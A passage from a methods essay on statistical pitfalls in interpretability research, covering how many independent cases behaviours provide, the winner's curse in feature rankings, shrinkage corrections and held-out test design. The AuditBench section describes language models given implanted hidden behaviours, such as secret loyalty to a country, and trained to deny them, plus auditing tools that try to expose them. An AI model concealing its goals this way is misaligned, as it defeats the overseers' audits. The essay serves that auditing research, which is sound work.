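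The last column is for a method that either works on a behaviour or doesn't. If it works on a share q of all behaviours, the chance that it works on n randomly chosen ones is qⁿ. Setting this chance to 2.5% gives the bound, q = 0.025^(1/n). Five successes out of five are still just compatible with a method that works on only about half of all behaviours.

Ruling out rare failures takes far more cases. Kaur (2026) does a similar calculation for safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 independent prompts to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answer. By the same arithmetic, showing that an interpretability method works on 99% of behaviours would take 299 behaviours without a failure, and nobody has a test set that large.

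Another solution, available in standard software, is to use cluster-robust standard errors, which keep all the prompts in the analysis and correct for the grouping. They are unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, cites about 50 groups as the standard minimum and puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes a Bayesian model in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution. This model makes good use of the prompts, but with five behaviours the answer will depend noticeably on the prior for how much behaviours differ.

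### AuditBench: 56 models, 14 behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest test sets for tools that look for hidden behaviours. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests or hostility to AI regulation. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on chats that show it or on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to disclose it, which gives four versions of each behaviour. An investigator agent, itself a language model, questions each model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

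For a claim about which tools find hidden behaviours in general, the number of independent cases is much closer to 14 than to 896. The 56 models include four versions of each of 14 behaviours, so the design effect is 1 + 3r, where r is the correlation between results for versions of the same behaviour. The 56 models are therefore equivalent to between 14 independent models (if r = 1) and 56 (if r = 0).

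White-box tools, which use the model's internal activations, sometimes helped but did worse than the best black-box tools, which use only its text. An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding a tool that generates many varied text prompts and returns the model's continuations raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. The two strongest each beat the chat-only agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

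Fourteen behaviours support some of these results better than others. A tool that made no difference would win on at least 8 of 14 behaviours about 40% of the time, so that count alone is little evidence that even the best white-box tools help. However, the count doesn't reflect the size of the gains, some of which were large. The text-continuation tool's 22.5-point advantage is much more secure. With 14 behaviours, the 95% interval extends 0.58 standard deviations either way, so it would include zero only if the advantage varied across behaviours with a standard deviation of more than 39 points.

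Smaller differences between tools are harder to establish, because the same tool can do very well on one behaviour and badly on another. When the agent received transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, its overall success rate fell by 4.6 points, but its successes on deference to users rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, while those on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested an add-on that trains models to describe their own learned behaviours. It reached 59% on AuditBench, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. With 14 behaviours, a 6-point lead is distinguishable from zero only if its standard deviation across behaviours is below about 10 points, and the Petri results suggest it could easily be larger.

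Shenoy and colleagues also report that the add-on produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models. The count would be the same whether the six failures involved six different behaviours or all four versions of one behaviour and two of another. The first pattern would suggest that success depends on how the model was trained, and the second that the method cannot detect certain behaviours.

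The repeated runs can still support narrower claims. On one model with the anti-regulation behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without SAE features and in 8 of 16 with them. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p is about 0.008 by Fisher's exact test), so the features probably did help on that model. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example to show a tool making a difference, and they had tuned their tools on this model and 11 others, which together covered six behaviours. Across all the models, SAEs provided little benefit.

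AuditBench also provides little evidence about variation between base models, since its main results all come from one. Its 14 behaviours are at best a sample of implanted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates interpretability tools in a similar way, notes that it is unclear whether such results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Fifteen pairs from five behaviours

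Another way to get more cases is to test the same behaviours on several models. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, did this for the problem of choosing the layer at which to steer. Normally researchers try every layer at several strengths, which took 110 runs per behaviour in their setup. They proposed a shortcut based on the activations used to build the steering direction, half of which come from examples with the behaviour and half from examples without it. For each layer they project these activations onto the steering direction and compute

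d′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

They then steer only at the layers with the highest d′. On multiple-choice questions, the top layer achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available from the full search, with 5 runs instead of 110. Trying the top three layers achieved 97%, with 15 runs.

The medians are over five behaviours on each of three models, which the researchers describe as 15 behaviour-model pairs. They point out that the conclusions therefore don't depend on any one 50-question test set. This reduces concern about measurement noise, but the pairs are not 15 independent cases for a claim about new behaviours.

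Their published results let us estimate r from the accuracy each pair loses when the top d′ layer is used instead of the best layer from the full search. For hallucination, the loss was 0.24, 0.32 and 0.18 on the three models, while no other pair lost more than 0.14. The estimated correlation within behaviours, r, is 0.71. With three models per behaviour, the design effect is 2.4, so the 15 pairs carry about as much information as six independent ones. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval for the average loss of 0.03 to 0.14. Using one average per behaviour gives an interval about twice as wide, from −0.04 to 0.20.

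However, the estimate of r depends almost entirely on hallucination. Without it, the correlation among the other four behaviours is slightly negative. The shortcut may be weak on some kinds of behaviour, and one of the five happened to be of that kind. Or hallucination may be a rare exception. We can't tell which from five behaviours, and testing three more models would not help much. A median over 15 pairs also hides the problem, since three bad results out of 15 hardly move it.

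With several behaviours and several models, the variance of the average has three parts:

(variance between behaviours)/B + (variance between models)/M + (remaining variance)/(BM)

where M is the number of models. Adding models shrinks the second and third parts but leaves the first alone. For a claim about new behaviours on new models, five behaviours and three models are both small numbers. Hundia and colleagues also tested the shortcut on open-ended text, where it still worked fairly well when they averaged activations over the whole response. This adds evidence about a more realistic setting, but they used the same five behaviours.

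### Starting from 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied many more behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They fixed a list of 67 in advance, steered three models toward one behaviour at a time, and measured the effects on all the others. They also tried to predict those side effects from the unsteered model.

The statistics mostly match the claims. A t-test across up to 96 prompts checks whether steering behaviour X changes behaviour Y, since that claim is about one pair of behaviours. The comparison of prediction methods resamples whole behaviours.

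The main results use only 52, 52 and 47 of the 67 behaviours as sources of side effects on the three models, because the researchers kept a behaviour only if steering toward it reliably changed that behaviour itself. This is reasonable, since a direction that fails to produce flattery can't be used to measure the side effects of steering toward flattery. But the results then apply only to behaviours that pass this filter. Someone with a new behaviour doesn't know beforehand whether it will pass, and between 22% and 30% of these did not, depending on the model. The filter also removes any direction that fails to change its own behaviour but changes several others, which would be a particularly unwelcome result.

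For the predictions, they applied a second filter to the behaviours that steering might affect, keeping only those that a linear probe could recognise reliably in the model's activations. This left 42, 37 and 46 of the 67 behaviours. They set the threshold before making any predictions and used only unsteered text, so they did not choose behaviours that happened to give good results. The selected behaviours still gave higher correlations than the full set. For new sources, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35, 0.39 and 0.35 on the selected behaviours, compared with 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27 on all 67.

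Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a similar filter on a smaller scale. Their method trains a small fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will learn it faster. They tested it on models with seven of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, chosen by preregistered criteria for how clearly each model showed its behaviour. The method distinguished all seven from the ordinary model. Seven successes out of seven give a lower bound of 0.59 on the success rate, but only for behaviours that would pass the same filter. Behaviours too faint to pass may well be harder to detect, and auditors need the most help with those.

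Even a long list of behaviours may contain only a few independent cases. In the side-effects study, steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and behaviours such as initiative, giving examples and scaffolding explanations moved together. This one pattern explained about 64% of the variation in the results. Ong and colleagues estimated the number of separate patterns with the participation ratio, (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, where the σ's are the singular values of the matrix of effects. The ratio equals n when n patterns each explain an equal share of the variation. By this measure, they found fewer than 5 separate patterns, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling the data.

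This doesn't mean that the study had only five cases, because on unsteered text the same 67 behaviours had about 30 effective dimensions, and about half of the significant side effects changed little after the researchers removed the dominant pattern. But a steering method that passes tests on ten behaviours that all involve longer answers might have passed nearly the same test ten times.

### Behaviours as a fixed list

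Researchers can reasonably argue against treating behaviours as a sample. A company may have to monitor five behaviours before releasing a model, and want to know which method works better on those five. If it tests all five, differences between behaviours are not a source of sampling error. *GYROval* cites a result by Abadie and colleagues that supports this. They found that whether to adjust for groups depends on how the researchers sampled the cases and assigned treatments, and that correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason by itself.

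The term A/B then disappears from the formula above, leaving only E/(Bm). For 5 behaviours with 50 prompts each and r = 0.2, the standard error falls to about 27% of its former value. The 250 prompts count as 250 cases, provided they are independent examples of the prompts that matter for each behaviour.

Researchers can also argue that it is unrealistic to treat the tested behaviours as a random sample. Nobody has a catalogue of all behaviours from which to draw five at random, and researchers instead choose ones that are well known, easy to grade or already in a public dataset. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* treats benchmark questions as draws from a hypothetical, infinite population, which is plausible when someone could write thousands more of the same kind. The corresponding population of behaviours is harder to define.

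This is a good reason to distrust the exact width of a behaviour-level interval, but it doesn't make the general claim any safer. A convenient selection of behaviours usually leaves more uncertainty about new ones than a random sample of the same size would, because methods may work best on the easy cases. The fixed-list analysis avoids this problem only because it makes no claim about other behaviours. Its small standard error doesn't apply to a sixth behaviour, so if the company adds one to its list, it has to test that one too. The average also can't replace the individual results, because a method can be clearly better on average over the five behaviours and still fail on the one that matters most.

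A paper that takes this approach should therefore name the behaviours in its conclusion, instead of saying that one method "outperforms" another. It should also report the result for each behaviour separately, as Hundia and colleagues did. Readers who care about those behaviours can then use the results directly, and readers interested in other behaviours can see how much the method's performance varies across the ones tested.

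## Why the top of a ranking looks better than it is

Researchers who have counted their cases correctly can put a fair margin of error on any feature or method they picked in advance. But they usually pick one because it scored well, and its score is then too high on average, even if every individual measurement is unbiased. A feature reaches the top of a ranking partly because of its real effect and partly because measurement errors happened to raise its score, and those errors won't recur in new data.

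### Optimism

Suppose researchers compare M candidates, which could be features or configurations. Candidate j has a true value μⱼ and an estimate yⱼ that is right on average, so E[yⱼ] = μⱼ. Write J for the candidate with the highest estimate, which is the one they will choose. J depends on the noise, so another round of data might produce a different winner. The optimism of the winning score is

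optimism = E[y_J − μ_J]

*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (Tan, Simon and Witten, 2014) uses the same definition for every position in a ranking, not only the top.

A short argument shows that optimism at the top is never negative. Let μ* be the highest true value, and let b be a candidate that has it. The highest estimate is always at least y_b, so its expectation is at least E[y_b], which is μ*. The winner's true value can't be above μ*, whichever candidate wins. Therefore

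E[y_J] ≥ μ* ≥ E[μ_J]

The expected maximum of the noisy estimates is at least the maximum of the true values. Van Hasselt proves this in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) and adds that the two are equal only if the best candidates are certain to have the highest estimates. The argument above doesn't assume normal or independent errors.

People in several fields have discovered this separately. In auctions it is called the winner's curse, because the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out that choosing the candidate with the highest score may still be the best decision, even though the score will exaggerate how good that candidate is.

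The top estimate is exaggerated more when the options' true values are closer together. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their paper on the optimizer's curse, give figures for three options with equally spaced true values and estimates with a standard error of 1. On average, the winning estimate is 0.85 too high if the true values are the same, 0.54 too high with a spacing of 1, and 0.07 too high with a spacing of 3. The original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of 1. That figure matches E[y_J] − μ*, which compares the winning estimate with the true value of the best option and so leaves out the loss from sometimes choosing a worse one.

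### Two million features with no effect

An SAE might have 2 million features, none of which affects the behaviour. If their attribution scores have independent normal errors with the same standard error, the top score will average about 5 standard errors above zero. The hundredth will average about 3.9, because a normal variable is more than 3.9 standard deviations above its mean about 1 time in 20,000, or 100 times in 2 million. The top 100 will average 4.1. Anyone who used the usual threshold of 2 standard errors would call all 100 features highly significant.

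Scores are inflated for features with real effects too, especially weak ones. If a feature's true score is 2 standard errors, its measured score has about a 3% chance of reaching the 3.9 needed for the top 100. When it gets in, its measured score averages 4.3, more than twice the true one. A feature with a true score of 6 nearly always makes the list, and its score there is inflated by less than 1% on average. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe the same pattern in online experiments at Meta, where the bias grows with the noise and the selection threshold and falls as the true effect gets larger.

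The figure of 5 is for normally distributed errors, and heavier tails would raise it. If the errors followed a double exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the top score would average 10.2 standard errors and the hundredth 6.5. Averaging over many pairs of completions makes the tails thinner. With double exponential errors in each of 35 pairs, the top score would average only about 5.4 standard errors. But some features may be active in just one or two pairs, so their averages depend almost entirely on one or two large values and their tails stay heavy. Van Hasselt cites an upper limit that holds for errors of any shape. If all the candidates are equally noisy, it comes to √(M − 1) standard errors, which is about 1,400 for 2 million features and too high to be useful in practice.

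Correlation between features reduces the optimism. Many SAE features have similar directions, and all the scores come from the same activations and gradients. Tan and colleagues prove that if all candidates have the same true value and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the optimism is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. The error that all candidates share moves their scores up or down together, so it doesn't affect which one ranks first. SAE features are more likely to be correlated in clusters than all to the same degree, which is roughly like having fewer features. This lowers the optimism only a little, because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates. If 2 million features behaved like 20,000 independent ones, the top score would still average 4.0.

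Researchers can estimate the net effect of the heavy tails and the correlations by shuffling the good and bad labels within pairs, which preserves both.

Collecting more pairs reduces this noise but not the consistent errors in the gradient estimate. If the estimate consistently overstates a feature's effect, that feature will stay near the top of the ranking until an intervention shows that the effect is smaller.

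### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier with brain scans. Functional MRI measures activity in about 100,000 small volumes called voxels, and researchers often select the voxels that respond to something and analyse only those. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) reviewed all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one analysis used the same data to select voxels and to test them, in a way that could bias the result. The review didn't conclude that all 57 papers were wrong in their main claims, since the biased analysis might be minor or the distortion small.

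To show how large the distortion can be, they used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select voxels that distinguished between any two of the conditions, and split the scans into training and test halves only afterwards. They then tried to decode from the test half which judgement the person was making and what kind of object was in the picture. Accuracy was above 90% for both, where guessing would give 50%, but the same procedure did about equally well on random numbers.

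Selecting voxels without using the test half reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. So the finding about the kind of object was real but exaggerated, and the finding about the judgement had come entirely from the selection, but nothing in the original results distinguished the two.

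A stricter selection rule doesn't solve the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under D. They located the region with a properly corrected test of A against D, then tested A against B on the same data. The second test should have been significant at the 5% level in about 5 of 100 runs, but it was significant in 20. The voxels at the edge of the region were selected partly because noise had raised their activity under A.

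Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe a version that is harder to notice. Researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, then find that the less active group became more active afterwards and the more active group became less active. Noise alone would produce this, because some neurons were in their group only by chance. Steering experiments could go wrong in the same way. If researchers steer only on the prompts that the unsteered model answered worst, the new answers will probably be better even if the feature does nothing.

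### Thirty-six configurations

A search over configurations has far fewer candidates than a search over features, but each candidate's score can be much noisier, because the independent cases are behaviours and only a few can be tested. Suppose researchers try all 36 combinations of three attribution formulas, four layers and three list lengths. They score each configuration by the rank correlation between attribution scores and measured effects, averaged over six behaviours. Suppose all 36 are equally good, and each one's correlation varies across behaviours with a standard deviation of 0.15.

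The standard error of each average is 0.15/√6, or 0.061. The highest of 36 independent normal variables is on average 2.12 standard deviations above their mean, so the winner's score is inflated by

2.12 × 0.061 ≈ 0.13

If the true correlation is 0.30, the researchers will typically report about 0.43.

In practice, some behaviours will be easy for every configuration and others hard, so the configurations' scores will be correlated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.75, the formula from Tan and colleagues gives a factor of √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, and the inflation falls to about 0.065. Real correlations will vary, because two versions that differ only in list length may score almost the same, while two attribution formulas may produce quite different scores.

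If the scores were independent, trying 288 configurations instead of 36 would raise the inflation only from 0.13 to about 0.18. The number of behaviours matters more. With 36 configurations, the inflation is 0.08 for 14 behaviours and 0.22 for two. A team with few behaviours would therefore have to cut its configurations to a handful to reduce the inflation much.

These figures assume that no configuration is better than the others. If one is better than the rest by 0.18 (three standard errors here), it will usually rank first, and its score will be only slightly inflated. But researchers normally compare configurations that all seem reasonable, so many may be about equally good.

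### 124 classifiers on shuffled labels

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured this inflation using gene measurements from two cancer studies. They randomly shuffled the labels marking which tissue samples were healthy, so the genes no longer contained any information about the labels but kept their realistic correlations with one another. They then tried to predict the labels with 124 classifiers, which combined ten standard methods with different numbers of genes, rules for selecting genes and tuning values. They estimated each classifier's error rate by cross-validation, so each estimate came from samples that the classifier hadn't been trained on.

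Over 20 shuffles, the lowest of the 124 error rates had a median of 31% on the colon cancer data and 41% on the prostate cancer data. The medians over all classifiers were 43% and 52%. A researcher who reported only the best classifier would seem to have found a modest signal in data that had none.

But the gap on the colon data isn't all luck. Of the 62 samples, 40 were tumours, so a classifier that always predicted "tumour" would be wrong only 35% of the time, and several methods had typical error rates close to that. The prostate data are a cleaner test because the two groups were almost the same size. If we treat each of the 102 prostate samples as an independent guess, an error rate has a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 124 independent classifiers would look about 13 points too good. The actual gap was 11 points, even though all the classifiers used the same samples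 and many were near copies.

Most of the inflation came from choosing the method rather than tuning it. With the number of genes and the selection rule fixed, picking the best result across the ten methods lowered the error from 43% to 34% on the colon data and from 52% to 46% on the prostate data. In interpretability, the corresponding choice might be between attribution formulas, or between attribution and a rival score, and researchers may not think of it as tuning. Tuning alone can also inflate results. Van Hasselt cites an experiment in which picking the best settings for a single type of classifier gave an estimated error of 41.7% when the true rate was 50%.

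Boulesteix and Strobl also ran all 124 classifiers on the real labels, using random subsets of the samples. The lowest error on the colon data stayed at 12% to 13% whether they used 60% of the samples or 95%. Each classifier should do worse with less data, but the error estimates also become noisier, which lowers the minimum. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Similarly, the best of many configurations could look as good in a study of five behaviours as in a study of ten, even though the smaller study would overstate its performance more.

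### Shrinking the estimates

One remedy is to correct the estimates afterwards. Suppose the true effects of the steered features vary around zero with variance t², and the measurements add errors with variance s². A measured effect y then has variance t² + s². Its covariance with the true effect is t², because the error is unrelated to the true effect. The best straight-line prediction of the true effect from the measured one has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of y, which gives

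estimate = y × t² / (t² + s²)

If the true effects and the errors are both normal, this is the best prediction of any kind. If the true effects average m instead of zero, the estimate shrinks toward m.

Suppose researchers steer with 200 features and the measured changes in a behaviour have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Repeated runs show that each measurement has a standard error of 6 points. The total variance is 100 and the error variance is 36, which leaves 64 for t², so the factor is 0.64. A measured effect of 30 points therefore gives an estimate of 19.2. Under this model, the strongest of the 200 features would have an average measured effect of 27.5 points and an average true effect of 17.6, a difference that multiplying by 0.64 removes.

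Shrinkage can also reorder a ranking. With the same t², a feature measured at 30 points with a standard error of 12 shrinks to 9.2, while one measured at 20 points with a standard error of 4 shrinks only to 16. Ranking by the raw numbers favours features with noisy measurements, so the top feature may not be the best choice when standard errors differ.

True effects are unlikely to follow a normal distribution if most features do nothing and a few do a lot. Tweedie's formula covers this case. For normal errors and any distribution of true effects,

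estimate = y + s² × (slope of log f at y)

where f is the density of all the measured effects. Far out to the right, f is falling, so the slope is negative and the estimate is below y. If f is normal with variance t² + s², the slope is −y/(t² + s²), which gives the previous formula again. According to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), the statistician Herbert Robbins first reported the formula in 1956. Its great convenience is that researchers can estimate f from the measured effects and never need to know the distribution of the true ones.

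*The Future of Indirect Evidence* (2010) applies Tweedie's formula to 6,033 genes from a prostate cancer study, with each gene's effect measured in standard errors. The top gene's score of 5.29 shrinks to an estimate of 4.11, while scores between −2 and 2 shrink almost to zero. Multiplying every score by the same factor could not do both. In the paper's terms, the top genes are "good" but have probably also been "lucky". If f, the density of the observed scores, is known exactly, the estimate of 4.11 is valid even though the researchers looked at this gene only because it ranked first.

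In practice f is also an estimate, and at the top of a list of 2 million features that estimate would rest on only a handful of features. Researchers also have to decide which features to pool. The same paper describes scans that compared dyslexic children with others at 15,443 points in the brain. Analysing the front and back halves separately found 281 significant points in the front and none in the back, but analysing them together found only 198. Pooling SAE features raises the same problem, since features for tone and features for medical vocabulary may have different ranges of effects.

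Tweedie's formula is also less reliable when the errors are correlated. Tan and colleagues suggest using the bootstrap instead. For an attribution ranking, researchers would draw 35 pairs at random from the original 35, with repeats allowed, and recompute every feature's average. They would then take the feature that ranks first in the new list, subtract its original score from its new one, and average this difference over many repetitions. This average estimates the optimism, and it accounts for the correlations because each redrawn pair includes the scores of all the features. But the procedure treats the original scores as the true ones, and they are already too spread out. If no feature had any effect and the errors were normal and independent, the estimate would be only about 70% of the actual optimism.

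Van Hasselt notes that for normal variables, among others, no estimator of the highest true value is unbiased in every case. Shrinkage is still much better than reporting the raw maximum, but new measurements depend on fewer assumptions.

### Fresh steering samples and the strongest of 200

The main comparison in the running example largely avoids this problem. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested their 100 attribution features on new completions, so any luck in the attribution scores that helped a feature onto the list would not carry over to the test. Sampling noise in the original completions therefore doesn't inflate the average steering effect of these features. The same is true of the 100 features they chose by activation, so the comparison between the two averages is fair in this respect.

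The 53% and 40% quoted for the "provocative" feature have a further upward bias, because that feature was chosen for ranking highest in the steering results themselves. Suppose each feature's misalignment rate was near 50% and came from 100 independent completions, giving a standard error of 5 points. The highest measured rate would then be about 14 points too high if all 200 features were equally strong, but hardly inflated if one feature was far ahead of the rest. The write-up gives no standard errors for individual features, so the inflation could be anywhere in this range.

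The overstatement may be small, because the same feature won in two experiments with separate completions, which would rarely happen by luck alone. So the feature is probably among the strongest, even if its percentages are somewhat high. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives a method for computing a confidence interval for a winner like this. The correction is larger when the winner has close competitors and shrinks toward zero as its lead grows.

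The band that shows the typical effect of random features is the right comparison only for one feature chosen in advance. If the band covers 95% of random features, about ten out of 200 useless ones would fall outside it. The strongest of 200 features should be compared with the strongest of 200 random features steered in the same way. Boulesteix and Strobl recommend the same kind of comparison for classifiers. They would report that the genes reduced the lowest error on the colon data from 31% with shuffled labels to 11% with the real ones.

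A more direct fix is to steer with the top-ranked feature again on new completions and report only the new result. This takes about 1/200 of the compute of the original search. The fix is harder to apply to configurations, because retesting the winning configuration requires either new behaviours or nested selection, which repeats the whole search with some of the behaviours left out.

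## What to hold out, and what each kind of held-out test shows

Held-out data can expose an error only if the source of the error differs between the held-out cases and the selection data. Steering again on new completions of the same prompts therefore removes luck in sampling but not in the choice of prompts. New prompts can have the same problem. If every flattery prompt in a study asks for an opinion on a poem, a ranking full of poetry features will also do well on held-out poems.

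### Five levels of held-out data

| What is new | Error it catches | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Completions from the same prompts | Luck in sampling | Features that matter only on these prompts |
| Prompts from the same source | Quirks of single prompts | Wording, format or topic that all the prompts share |
| Templates or topics | Dependence on one wording or subject | Choices tuned to this behaviour |
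| Behaviours | Choices tuned to the behaviours already studied | Quirks of one model or its SAE |
| Models | Quirks of one model | Anything the models and their tests have in common |

A random split of a prompt set only tests new prompts from the same source, which may prove little. A simple way to check is to train a classifier on the prompts' word counts alone, with no access to any model's activations. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that such a classifier separated the two classes of held-out prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Any direction that tracked the format of the prompts would have passed the same test, so a high held-out score on those prompts is weak evidence about what the model represents.

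Holding out templates or topics makes this shortcut harder to use. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out whole types of scenario. For example, if the test scenarios are set in a company, none of the training scenarios are. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trains probes on four types of error and tests them on a fifth. A probe that has learned only the surface features of the training errors should fail on the fifth type.

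There is no reason to expect a list of flattery features to work for false health advice, so a test on new behaviours is usually a test of the method that made the list. *PULSE* (2026) comes close to such a test. It learns weights on SAE features and uses them to choose worked examples for a prompt. Across four text-classification datasets, weights learned on one dataset and used on another gave an average accuracy of 76.05%, compared with 77.34% for weights learned on the same dataset. But two of the four datasets contain opinions, one about restaurants and the other about laptops, and moving between them is closer to a change of topic than a change of behaviour. Weights learned on three datasets combined and used on the fourth fell furthest behind same-dataset weights on AGNews, where the task is to sort news stories by subject.

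Each feature also belongs to one SAE, so a test on a new model usually tests the method too. Such a test doesn't automatically include the weaker held-out tests. Hundia and colleagues used the same five behaviours on all three of their models, so changing the model didn't test any new behaviours.

### New texts and new kinds of change

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran held-out tests of different strengths in one study. They asked which SAE features change when someone rewrites a prompt without changing the request. They used 1,000 prompts and six kinds of rewriting, such as adding irrelevant context or changing the punctuation. Each kind had five operators (different ways of making the change), and each operator had three realisations (the actual texts), giving 15 variants of each prompt for each kind.

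Their method selects features whose activations show large, recurring changes. Let δ be a feature's activation on a variant minus its activation on the original prompt. A feature qualifies if it responds to at least four of the five operators, at least 80% of those responses have the same sign, and its average |δ| is among the 400 largest. It keeps up to 20 of these, choosing those with the largest average |δ|, and records whether each one's activation rose or fell.

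When Mei and Ma selected features on one realisation of each operator and tested them on the other two, the features moved in the recorded direction 95.2% of the time. When they withheld an entire operator, the figure fell to 89.4% if features had to respond to all four remaining operators, and to 84.8% if three were enough. A study that held out only new realisations would therefore have reported a failure rate of about 5%, when the rate for a new way of rewriting prompts was about 11% or 15%.

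As a baseline for the 95.2%, random features from the same pool of 400 candidates moved in a consistent direction 75.8% of the time on new realisations, so much of the consistency comes from testing only features that respond strongly. Random features would probably do worse on a withheld operator too, so it is hard to say how much of the method's advantage remains there.

A withheld operator still does the same kind of rewriting. Another of their experiments compares different kinds, using linear classifiers that detect harmful prompts from SAE features in two models. Features selected for one kind of rewriting accounted for 43% and 56% of the total contribution to changes in the classifier's score under that kind. Features selected for a different kind accounted for 33% and 44%, or about three quarters as much. The selected features seem to respond partly to the specific kind of rewriting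 and partly to rewriting in general. All of these tests measure activations without intervening on the language model.

### A ranking that follows surface words

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines a feature ranking that would have looked sound on most held-out data. Researchers often find "reasoning features" by comparing activations on written-out reasoning with activations on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference in mean activation divided by the pooled standard deviation, and took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For one combination, they also ranked features by AUROC and by how much more often they fire on reasoning than on ordinary text, and the three lists overlapped substantially.

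That agreement offers limited reassurance because any difference between the two kinds of text can raise all three scores. Written-out reasoning is full of phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down". Held-out reasoning from the same source contains them too, so a feature that detects such phrases would pass.

To break the link, the researchers inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. In their main experiments, this raised activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations in 45% to 90% of the features, and by at least 0.8 in 23% to 66%. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on real reasoning.

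For features that didn't respond, a language model wrote ordinary texts meant to activate them and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to activate them. None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a reasoning feature. One fired on directions for hikers crossing a mountain pass, apparently because they had the form "to do this, you first need to". The test is harsh, since the language model could try up to ten rounds of counterexamples, and there is no known reasoning feature to use as a positive control. The result refutes the claim that these features respond only to reasoning, but a feature could fail the test and still play some part in reasoning.

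Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose reasoning adds a fixed cue of size 1 along one direction, plus variation of total size 1 spread evenly over 100 others. The variation along each of those 100 then has a typical size of 0.1. A common sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue keeps 64% of its squared size and the variation keeps about 1%. This model simplifies how an SAE encodes an activation, but it makes the experimental result less surprising.

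A second source of reasoning text would have revealed the problem earlier. In six layers of the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 from a set of mathematics problems and the top 100 from a set of general questions had only 11 to 32 features in common.

### Averages that hold for part of the data

Even a correct average effect may come from only some of the prompts. The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes how this happens. Suppose an intervention raises the measured outcome by 4 on half the prompts and does nothing on the rest. The average effect is 2, and a random held-out sample will also average about 2 because it has the same mixture of prompts. If the feature is then used where only one prompt in ten is of the affected kind, the average effect will be 0.4.

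The post gives two cases from its author's own work. In the first, a model should complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An SAE feature seemed important across the whole dataset, but it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as "John" does here. In the second, a model's average stated belief in gun rights rose smoothly with steering strength, but a significant fraction of examples moved the wrong way.

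The average is still the right number for someone who will steer on the same mixture of prompts. For other uses, the author recommends reporting the variance next to the mean, but admits that trying many explanations for the variance would look like p-hacking. Held-out data can help with this, because researchers can search the selection data freely for slices, write down the ones they find, and test only those on held-out prompts. If effects are estimated from a few sampled completions, some prompts will appear to move the wrong way by chance. The right test is then to sample new completions from the same prompts, because the claim is about those prompts.

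### Leaks

All of this assumes that the held-out cases had no influence on the choices under test. That assumption probably fails most often when researchers split the data row by row and some rows are near-copies of others. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes sort a model's vocabulary into categories. With a row-by-row split, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in the training data. Keeping variants on the same side of the split lowered the median accuracy for Pythia-160M only from 0.874 to 0.841, but in one case accuracy stayed at 0.5, so the apparent success there had come entirely from the variants.

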